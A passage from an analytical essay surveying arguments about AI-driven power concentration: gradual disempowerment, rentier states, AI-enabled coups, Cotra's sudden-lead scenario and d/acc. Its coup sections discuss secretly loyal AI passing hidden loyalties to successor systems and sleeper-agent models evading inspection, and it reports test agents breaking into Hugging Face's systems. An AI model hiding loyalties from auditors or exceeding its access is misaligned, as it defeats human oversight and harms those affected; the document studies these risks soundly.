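Implicit control, the less familiar idea, is the control people have because a government needs them to carry out its decisions. Suppose a government decides to cut off food to a rebellious city. Voters could punish it at the next election, which would be explicit control. But the government also needs clerks to draw up the orders, truck drivers to turn back and police to man the roadblocks, and any of them might refuse, tell a journalist or do the job badly. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and a government could remove it without changing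 any laws by automating all those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because they have never lived without it.

Competition still drives the change, as in Critch's story, but the argument adds the most support to premise 6, the claim that losers cannot easily recover. Bystanders who lose a contest can usually strike, vote, migrate or rebel. Most of these responses work better when somebody needs the people who make them.

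### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment in each of the three systems. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need.

Most people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people receive 60 of them. If the economy then grows a hundredfold while their income triples, they receive 180 units out of 10,000. They are much richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 1.8%, so most producers have little reason to care what they want. People could also end up with less than before in absolute terms if the rest of the economy competes with them for land, energy or raw materials. For example, if the price of land rises tenfold while their income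 triples, they can afford only 30% as much land as before.

Culture here means the ideas, customs, stories and beliefs that people copy from one another. Until now, a belief that stopped its followers from working or staying alive tended to disappear with them. AI removes this limit, because an ideology that is ruinous for people can keep spreading if machines do the work and write the books. Tom Davidson, a researcher who doubts much of the paper, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In the relative case, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and people shape little of it. In the absolute case, the culture around people works against their interests, or they can no longer follow it.

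Davidson expects people to keep control of culture through demand. If they have most of the money, they will pay for what suits them, and others will copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit replied that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that he believes influence right-wing debate in the United States and even Elon Musk's opinions. Another participant doubted that sheer volume would win, because if a small budget is enough to make content about as engaging as possible, groups on the side of humanity could fund 1% of the content and still compete. Kulveit's example weakens Davidson's argument by showing that poor producers can influence rich consumers, but it also suggests that a poorly funded human side might be able to compete.

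The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep them reasonably productive and willing to cooperate. If AI supplied the revenue, force and administration, citizens might still receive excellent services but have almost no say in them, which would be relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if the state stopped protecting their property or lives, or if AI wrote and applied laws too complicated for any citizen to use.

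A loss in one system can weaken people's influence over the others. People without wages have less to give to parties, newspapers and campaigns, so the companies that pay most of the tax get more of the government's attention. Those companies can then get rules passed that increase their income. If the culture also comes to treat human judgement as slow and unreliable, voters may see nothing wrong with this.

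Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't keep one another healthy instead, given that they start out fairly good. One of the paper's authors answered that the feedback could easily go either way. That is true, but it means the feedback can only magnify a change that something else started. In the paper, the most likely starting point is the fall in demand for human work, so the argument depends heavily on what happens to income after demand falls.

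A government could replace lost wages with a regular payment to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then rely on the government for their whole income while the government relied on them for very little.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the argument about the state in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies offered free meals and laundry because they needed programmers who could easily go elsewhere.

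Some governments already get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they collect rents from the resource. Many suffer from the "resource curse", with slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine attribute this largely to incentives, since a ruler who earns money from oil wells needs roads to the port more than he needs schools. They expect AI to give governments and companies similar incentives. Many parents might still want a human teacher, for example, but the state would no longer gain by paying for one.

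AI could be worse than oil in some ways. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out, but AI would not run out. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and army, and AI with robots might eventually do that work. One objection is that oil states sell to foreign customers, who would have no wages to spend in a fully automated world. Drago and Laine reply that powerful companies and states would sell to one another, much as in Critch's production web. A café chain would close for lack of customers, but landlords and energy companies could earn more than ever.

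How well people live in oil states varies far more than the term "resource curse" suggests. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from then on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

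Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund has grown to more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, the average rich country got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. By their figures, oil provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say the curse is taking hold when other states' revenues start to look like these. But Norway and Congo get almost the same share of revenue from resources, and nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live in extreme poverty.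 The higher the share, the more a government could neglect its people without losing much revenue, but whether it does seems to depend on institutions and fear of revolt.

On that evidence, two things protect citizens of rentier states: good institutions that existed before the money arrived, and the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to undermine the threat of revolt, because a government with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones could find and defeat most rebels. They add that a ruler who gives way to a revolt can later break his promises. Established democracies would still have their institutions, but Drago and Laine think even these would be under strain, because a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind countries that didn't.

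One chapter of the same work warns that today's distribution of power could become permanent, because people born without capital would be unable to work their way up. Both arguments rest on the assumption that people won much of their influence by being useful. The history of mass armies and industrial labour can help to test that assumption.

### What a strike would cost

An invented example makes the loss of bargaining power easier to measure. A state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from labour, through taxes on wages and workers' purchases. After automation it still raises 100, but only 20 come from labour and 80 come from companies that run on AI. In each case, workers go on general strike and demand a single payment of 30 units. For simplicity, the strike stops all revenue from labour and nothing else.

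| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from labour | 80 | 20 |
| Cost to the state of a one-month strike | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Length of strike that costs as much as the payment | 4.5 months | 18 months |

Before automation, a government saves money by giving in if it expects the strike to last more than four and a half months. After automation, the strikers must be able to hold out for a year and a half, probably with smaller savings.

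The example understates the change in one respect, because a real strike before automation would also hit company profits, so the state might lose nearly all of its 100 units over a year. But the example could overstate the change if the last human workers hold critical jobs, such as maintaining the power stations that the AI companies depend on. Their strike could stop the other 80 units too. A few thousand such workers might then have more bargaining power than millions had before, at least until machines could replace them.

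The example leaves out votes, law and ownership. A government that must win a majority to stay in office needs voters even if they pay little tax. A court may order it to pay pensions it would rather cut. If citizens own the AI companies, much of the other 80 units comes from their property.

It also assumes that total revenue stays the same. If automation raised revenue to 1,000 units, the strikers' demand would fall from 30% of the budget to 3%, and the government might pay it out of decency or to avoid trouble. Automation could therefore make generosity much cheaper for a state while removing one of the state's main reasons to be generous.

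### Whether owning capital would be enough

People who own shares, land or machines would still have an income if wages disappeared, and Davidson bases his reply to the economic part of the paper on this point. If AIs earn nothing, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AIs do earn wages, competition should keep their wages close to the cost of running them, since companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

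One participant in the discussion answered that, by the same reasoning, no company could ever grow, because competition would consume all its revenue. Some AIs, like some companies, might earn a surplus and reinvest it. Davidson agreed that AI wages would probably stay above running costs, but he expected the gap to be small.

Kulveit's first answer, drawn from an essay by Beren Millidge that his paper summarises, is that owners of capital may struggle to keep their share of the economy as new technology remakes it. An index fund buys shares in companies already on the stock market, but much of the growth may come from companies that don't yet exist or don't sell shares to the public. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant noted that the same rules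 would keep out most AIs. Davidson concluded that such rules favour the people who are allowed to invest, which answers the concern for humanity as a whole but doesn't help ordinary savers.

Kulveit also argued that people may own an income in name but have no say over it. The British tax authority still collects revenue for "His Majesty", who once had much say in how to raise and spend it and now has almost none. A critic replied that English kings did not lose power slowly and peacefully, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. In the critic's view, the closest equivalent would be AIs violently taking over some countries and the rest then giving in. The critic is right about how kings lost power, but the example still shows that a legal title can outlast the power that came with it.

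Finally, property is safe only while the state enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more in future, since property already depends entirely on the state. The reply was that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it applies equally to government payments and shares.

Davidson proposed a way to give everyone a lasting income of their own, so that they would not depend on a new payment each year. A government would tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. A later government could still seize the shares or repeal the law, but taking property from every citizen would probably be harder than cutting a benefit. The strike example suggests that people will find such a law easier to win while the state still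 needs their work.

Matthew Barnett questioned whether a relative loss would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he observed that the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution and that people don't generally regard this as bad. This is a good point as long as the loss stays relative, but the example of land prices shows how it might become absolute even if everyone's income keeps rising.

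### Whether the people in charge would lose control too

Davidson accepts that power could become extremely concentrated as most people lose their economic value, but he doubts that the few who remain in power would lose control as well. Like Shulman in the debate with Critch, he expects the leaders to be few enough to strike a deal once aligned AI advisers warn them of the danger. He thinks there would be a few dozen of them, and that dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

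Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted that humans would lose control this way if developers can make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He cited Christiano's reply to Critch, but his own argument assumes less cooperation. Shareholders, directors and officials all want to keep their power, so each would ask an AI whether a proposed change would reduce it, and oppose the change if so. Selfishness alone should therefore keep some humans in control. Greenblatt conceded that power among those humans might be extremely unequal, and that industry might destroy most of the natural world.

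One author called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly answered. He replied that competition happens at many levels at once, and that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is very hard, people might walk into the trap knowingly. Another author, answering Davidson, described a bargain that would tempt even a well-informed leader, who would get a hundred years of wealth and power before his AI takes full control. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because even those who plan for the long term have to survive until then. This is a stronger reply than the general appeal to competition, because it explains why good advice might not help. It still requires leaders to care very little about what happens after they are gone.

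Steve Byrnes also objected in the LessWrong discussion that advice from an AI that follows the wishes of foolish people won't make them wise. If half the people deciding on a treaty let their AIs negotiate and the other half think the idea is stupid, he argued, the race continues. Greenblatt answered that he only needed some people to ask for advice and keep their power, which is much easier to achieve than a successful treaty.

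Kulveit disagreed about whom the advisers would be loyal to. He expects companies and governments to align AI with the organisation rather than with any one person in it. Chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them. In his example, a citizen asks a government AI whether people are losing power. The AI politely says yes, explains that it cannot help with anything that might destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead. Davidson asked why the people in office would not notice and change the AI's goals. Kulveit thinks that a government AI loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and that both the state and its citizens would fight this.

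The two sides also use "aligned" differently. Kulveit means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and copes tolerably well when those wants conflict. He agrees that his argument would fail if the word meant carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. The author who described the hundred-year bargain gave another reason for doubt: safe systems may perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competitors might refuse to use a known solution. Greenblatt's objection depends on this gap in performance being small, so the disagreement is partly about the size of the gap, which nobody yet knows.

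Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones selling products based on their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths, and eventually the companies' own directors have no honest adviser either. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because companies need truthful AI for any work whose results they can check.

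Because the process would be slow, Davidson suggested leaving most of the work until the problem is easier to see and AI can help solve it. That is reasonable advice for a small group that expects to stay in charge, but the people who need a remedy would lose bargaining power while they waited. Davidson is more worried that a few people will use AI to seize control on purpose, which would concentrate power in the same way but faster.

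## The view that deliberate seizure of power is the greater danger

Davidson's larger worry, that a few people will use AI to seize control on purpose, is the main rival to both arguments described so far. In a race or in gradual disempowerment, the harm comes from many people who each respond to pressure, while on this view the worst outcomes require someone who wants control and gets a chance to take it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI.

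They make no claim about how many such people would try. Their case depends on people having the opportunity, and on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ computing operations a second. Estimates of what a human brain uses run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion systems at human speed. Even a million is not far short of the 1.5 million people who run Amazon, a figure given in *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

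### AI that answers to one leader

Soldiers sometimes refuse to join a coup, and officials sometimes resign rather than carry out an order. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee giving his personal views, quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have "nothing to support them but" opinion. Kulveit and colleagues described the same dependence as implicit control and worried that automation would weaken it over time. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader could remove it deliberately by replacing staff with AI systems loyal to him alone.

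Much of this could happen before anyone plans a coup. In one of their invented cases, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another case, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that will follow any lawful instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits as well, but the managers reply that these would slow the work. The head of state and the managers have ordinary reasons to want obedient workers, but each ends up with a workforce that might also obey a much worse order.

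Making AI follow the law is an obvious safeguard against a seizure of power, but the law is least clear in a constitutional crisis, when the safeguard is most needed. A court and a president may each claim to be acting legally. An AI system may also lack the information about recent events needed to judge their claims, or a leader may give it false information. Developers could make the system refuse every doubtful order, but it would then often refuse legitimate ones too, giving governments a good reason to buy a different system.

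### Loyalties that nobody else knows about

A leader who cannot get openly loyal AI into the government might try to install secretly loyal AI instead. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a spy, who appears to serve one institution while working for another. The head of an AI company is best placed to create one, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who would have noticed. Once one generation of systems has a hidden loyalty, it can pass that loyalty to the next generation it helps build. The government or the army might eventually buy these later systems without knowing about the loyalty.

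Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. These experiments show that a hidden goal is possible, but not that a company could get one past a serious inspection. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, they considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that getting it into a prominent system unnoticed would take too much technical work. They expect advances in AI to make concealment easier, though the same advances should help inspectors, who can test a system on huge numbers of inputs, study its internal workings and search its training data. If the inspectors' own AI is much weaker than the company's, or the company won't show them its training data, they may miss what a better-equipped team would find.

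### Capabilities that only a few people can use

If everyone had equally good AI, would-be rulers could keep one another in check, but Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to narrow. Training the most advanced models costs more each year, governments may merge rival projects for security, and the first project to automate its own research may gain a growing lead over the rest. However, they acknowledge that the computation needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups can often copy the best models a year or two later.

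Access to the best models could also narrow inside a company, and counting rival companies would not reveal this. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Many employees now need those models to do their jobs, but if AI takes over the research, hardly anyone below the top will need access to the best one. Executives could then demand unrestricted access for themselves on grounds of productivity or security, and the colleagues who might have objected or told a journalist would no longer be there.

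Davidson and colleagues recommend rules requiring AI to refuse to help with a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and computer security that binds even senior executives. They want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. They admit that a powerful leader could cancel some of these measures, but answer that no one person could cancel all of them, and that a leader may never consider seizing power unless a clear opportunity appears. The second answer is persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to become a better person, though it does require the protections to be in place before such an opportunity appears.

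### How a short lead becomes a large one

The danger from exclusive access seems remote while several companies have similar AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) how that could change quickly even if all of them keep working equally hard. She begins by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI already finds weaknesses in important software faster than people can repair them without its help. This is tolerable as long as the defenders can get AI about as good as the attackers'.

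At present, rivals can defend against the leading AI company because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But defence depends on the difference in capability, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader can make years of progress in those few months.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over the research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years do now. That is nine times the usual pace. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and each company speeds up ninefold when it reaches the same level of capability. Suppose also that the easy improvements run out after eight months at that speed, and progress returns to its old pace. The table shows the effect, with capability measured in months of progress at the old pace, counted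 from where the follower starts.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 8 | 76 | 40 | 36 |
| 12 | 80 | 76 | 4 |

The follower is never more than four months behind the leader, but for a time this leaves it three years behind in capability, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If the leader does nothing lasting with its advantage, the gap closes by the end of the year. But Davidson and colleagues think the leader might use its advantage to buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors, or sabotage them. The gap opens only if research speeds up this sharply, and Cotra says her argument depends on that pace.

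She argues that during such a period, ordinary institutions and every other company's AI might be too weak to defend anyone against the leading company's AI. The police and the army would have to rely on that company for protection from its own AI. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that could threaten even the American military.

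### Cotra's remedies

Cotra proposes that any model a company uses internally should be on sale to everyone. In the table, a government or a competitor could then buy the leader's level of capability at month 4 instead of waiting until month 8. Cotra also proposes that companies should train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. An outside body would have to check compliance with both proposals.

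The first proposal would give dangerous capabilities to anyone who could pay. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to keep their strongest hacking and military capabilities from the public for safety, so they suggest sharing them with chosen institutions instead. Access might also be worth less than it sounds if the leading company owned most of the chips and could run far more copies than its customers. The second proposal avoids these problems but does little to restrain a government that can change the law.

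Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but doubts that anyone could arrange it precisely. Keeping them level would also conflict with safety, since companies in a tighter race have less time to make their AI safe and controllable. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a bigger margin can take more precautions. A wide lead would thus reduce the risk of an accident while giving the winner more power over everyone else. Cotra's two proposals aim to let one company lead without letting it take control. In a comment on her post, Nate Sharpe suggested avoiding the dilemma by keeping AI below the level of human researchers, though that would require the kind of agreement that rivals find hardest to make.

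### Who would be likeliest to take control

Another commenter, Linch, thought governments would probably take over AI companies, wholly or partly, before any company could overpower a government. An estimate published in November 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where Hadshar works, supports a similar conclusion. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a summary of it posted on the forum LessWrong under the name nonplus (2026), gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

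That figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and AI reliably doing what the people controlling it intend. Someone who gives this combination a 50% chance would therefore add only about 11.5 percentage points to an overall forecast, plus something for cases where one of the conditions fails. Davidson and colleagues think a coup could happen in those cases too, if its leaders mistakenly trusted AI that later took power for itself.

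More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. An alliance with the head of government removes that obstacle. The autocrat doesn't need a coup, because he already controls his own country and only has to outgrow the others.

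The reasoning about companies is sensible, but it assumes that the government notices in time. Davidson and colleagues fear that a few executives could hide how good their best AI is, even from most of their own staff, and in Cotra's scenario the decisive period may last only months. Readers who find these possibilities likely have reason to raise the 8%. Those who expect governments to watch companies closely may accept it, but they then have more reason to worry about who is in charge of the government.

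nonplus, who gives wide ranges for these numbers, describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose a bad assumption, but it doesn't add evidence. Critch's estimate for a takeover by a single power was far lower, though he did not assume that superintelligence would arrive and was judging a somewhat different outcome.

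### What a race gives an ambitious leader

The two largest routes in the Forethought estimate are connected, because trying to prevent one concentration of power may help bring about the other. A democratic government that fears an autocracy will get ahead has a strong reason to hurry, and therefore a strong reason to work closely with its leading AI company.

In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company called Apex automates AI research in 2029, with Chinese competitors only months behind. To stay ahead of China, the American government puts all its AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. By 2035,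 the executives could seize the council outright but have no need to, because their AI already steers its decisions.

The government created the council because it feared a rival, and the executives then used it to pursue their own ambitions. Davidson and colleagues also list competition among the reasons an army might adopt loyal AI too hastily. They think a person who ends up seizing power will probably start out wanting much less, and may come to believe that holding back would lead to a catastrophe. Such a person resembles the pressured competitor in the competition argument, except that he seeks control over other people, while the competitor may gain it only as a side effect.

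Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose testing whether a change in one person's behaviour would prevent much of the harm. For seizures of power, the test gives a mixed result. Suppose ten leaders each get an opportunity to seize power, and each has a 5% chance of taking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Replacing one of the ten with somebody who would never try lowers it only to 37%, while removing eight of the ten opportunities lowers it to about 10%. Each seizure would be a deliberate act by an identifiable person, but most of the danger would come from so many people having the opportunity.

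The two views differ most over what to do. Merging all the competing projects into one would end the race between them, which appeals to people who mainly fear competition, but it would also put the strongest AI under a single authority. Davidson and colleagues consider this much more dangerous than having several similar companies, partly because nobody outside the project would be skilled enough to audit it. They advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to include safeguards against a coup in any plan to centralise.

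A small group could also gain control without breaking a law. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, reports that Hadshar, a co-author of the coups report, can imagine extreme concentration without a coup. In the scenario in the interview transcript, Americans still vote, and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People are getting rich and go along with it, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public believes. Hadshar's view suggests that deliberate seizure is best seen as one way power can become concentrated, alongside the economic changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. 80,000 Hours found that experts disagreed about which matters most, and was most concerned about the two in combination with a public that can no longer tell what is going on.

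### Whether concentrated power is already a catastrophe

None of this shows that the result would be a catastrophe. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, and that has not been a catastrophe. A market share is much less than the power to decide what happens to other people, but even that power can be limited to one institution or country. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that had captured a government might still be a long way from controlling the future. The arguments it lists against its own position include the possibilities that the future might be all right under a few rulers and that concentration could reduce other dangers from AI.

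Forethought's figure of 23% is only for control by fewer than 25 people. Forecasting disaster also requires judging how likely they are to keep control and how likely they are to use it terribly. If, to use invented percentages, 60% of such groups kept their power and half of those did something disastrous with it, the chance of disaster would be about 7%.

80,000 Hours would reply that a world in which almost nobody has a say is already badly wrong, even if life in it is comfortable. That is a reasonable moral position, but it uses "catastrophe" to mean something very different from mass death. Davidson and colleagues give a further reason to expect the deadlier kind. After a coup, the new ruler could use loyal AI to replace even the allies who helped him, leaving nobody who could stop an atrocity by refusing to take part. He could also use that AI to stay in power indefinitely.

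Some autocrats, like Oman's, have looked after their people well. Fear of revolt may have given them a reason to do so, but a ruler with an army of loyal machines would have little need to fear one, so his people would have to depend on his goodwill.

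## The view that wide access to the technology protects people

People who depend on one ruler's goodwill would be safer if others had equally powerful machines. OpenAI's founders made this argument when they launched the organisation in December 2015. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, its first co-chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that they would rather have many AIs than a few. Altman said that most people are good and their combined strength contains the rest, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. On this view, nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it. Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, though the company later kept the parameters of its strongest models private.

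Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the interview and answers it with a fable. In 1920, some far-sighted people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists find a design that anyone can build from car parts, but a small mistake in assembly will blow up half the planet. They send the instructions to every household. This stops any country from monopolising the bomb, but within a week assembly mistakes have destroyed both halves of the planet.

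Alexander argued that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who would test an AI for years before running it, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr Good can win only with a large head start, and he loses it if he publishes his results. Neither of them needs to intend harm. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is certain if the leader has no margin over its rival and feels any enmity towards it.

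Alexander also thought the fear of a monopolist was exaggerated. If a company were slowly becoming stronger than the government, he expected the government to step in well before it was overtaken, perhaps when the company was a quarter as powerful. If a company could overtake the government quickly, AI must be able to outgrow the American military almost overnight, and he argued that nobody should then be giving the research to malicious people. This reasoning works well against a company acting alone, but it has little bearing on a head of government who joins forces with the company, which is one of the most likely routes to extreme power in the Forethought estimate.

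He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. So far, events have supported the assumption about speed more than the one about control. AI took years rather than weeks to progress from toy systems to expert work, and several companies kept pace with one another. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

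### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looked for a way to spread power without giving careless people dangerous tools. Buterin (2023) argued in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. Some inventions improve the world more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that other inventions do, but people pursuing profit won't automatically choose them. He called his programme "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. Unchained quotes his complaint that both camps in the AI debate had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

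Defence and decentralisation are compatible because a purely defensive tool gives its owner no power over anyone else. Giving every household a vaccine or an air filter makes nobody more threatening. Jervis made the same point about bars on windows, and d/acc is in effect a plan to develop and spread more tools of this kind. Where it succeeds, it weakens both the security dilemma and the advantage that any one holder of a technology has over others.

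Bostrom had proposed something similar, called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen (2024) explains in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* why the order of invention can matter. A working missile shield would have a very different effect if it came before several countries had deployed intercontinental missiles than if it came after. But Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs". For example, an AI that finds weaknesses in its owner's software can also find them in other people's.

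Buterin seems to have taken this difficulty seriously. According to Bitcoinist, he restated d/acc with more restraint in January 2025, adding strong liability rules and regulation to the faster work on protection. He returned to the theme at the end of that year in an essay, "Balance of Power". CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* summarises its argument that government, business and the crowd all drive progress, but each becomes dangerous when it holds too much power.

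Buterin's latest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), came on 28 November 2026 in reply to Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026). Alexander had defended a fallback he called Plan C, for a world that fails to agree on a pause. The safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as possible, stop together, and use their lead to make AI safe before their rivals caught up. Buterin argued that this is effectively the same as the openly domineering plans of people who want their own side to win, since each assumes that "we are the good guys" and must therefore build the dangerous thing first. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports the objection that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might treat the others' progress as a threat.

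In place of Plan C, Buterin wants to distribute defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's trained parameters between jurisdictions. A second report, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), adds cryptographic checks, oversight across borders and public access to model parameters. Public access is hard to reconcile with the sandbox. If three countries each hold a third of a model, none of them can run it alone, but that protection disappears once anyone can download the whole model. The two proposals must therefore apply to different models, and whoever decides which models are too dangerous to publish would have considerable power.

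### AI as an ordinary technology

Buterin's plan allows for the possibility that AI could transform the world within a few years, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption can't move faster than organisations can learn and reorganise. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine, rules and caution slow adoption further.

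If this is right, premise 1 of the competition argument is much weaker. A better model wouldn't quickly make its holder far more capable than everyone else, because putting the model to use in a slow-moving world would take time. Other people would have time to catch up or adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. An AI asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to tell whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud, so making the model refuse is a poor defence. Email filters and banks' fraud checks can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting access because such limits are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall. The limits would also leave only a handful of suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's model could affect every product built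 on it.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related sceptical argument that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the useful remedies are closer at hand than either alarmists or their critics suppose. Its two authors claim no special knowledge of AI but have long experience of disputes over environmental catastrophe. They also accept that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

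The forecast of slow adoption is most convincing for hospitals, schools and courts, and less so for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day it works. Cotra's case for a sudden lead depends on that use. Slow adoption also does little to protect bystanders from other people's AI when it can reach them directly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they didn't need Hugging Face to adopt them first. Resilience would have helped there, and it is worth funding even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed of adoption.

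### Cheaper bargaining

Another hope is that AI could settle the conflicts. Critch touched on this when he suggested that automated firms would negotiate better than people do. The reasoning goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people with clear legal rights would reach an efficient result if bargaining cost nothing. Bargaining usually costs a lot, so many worthwhile deals never happen.

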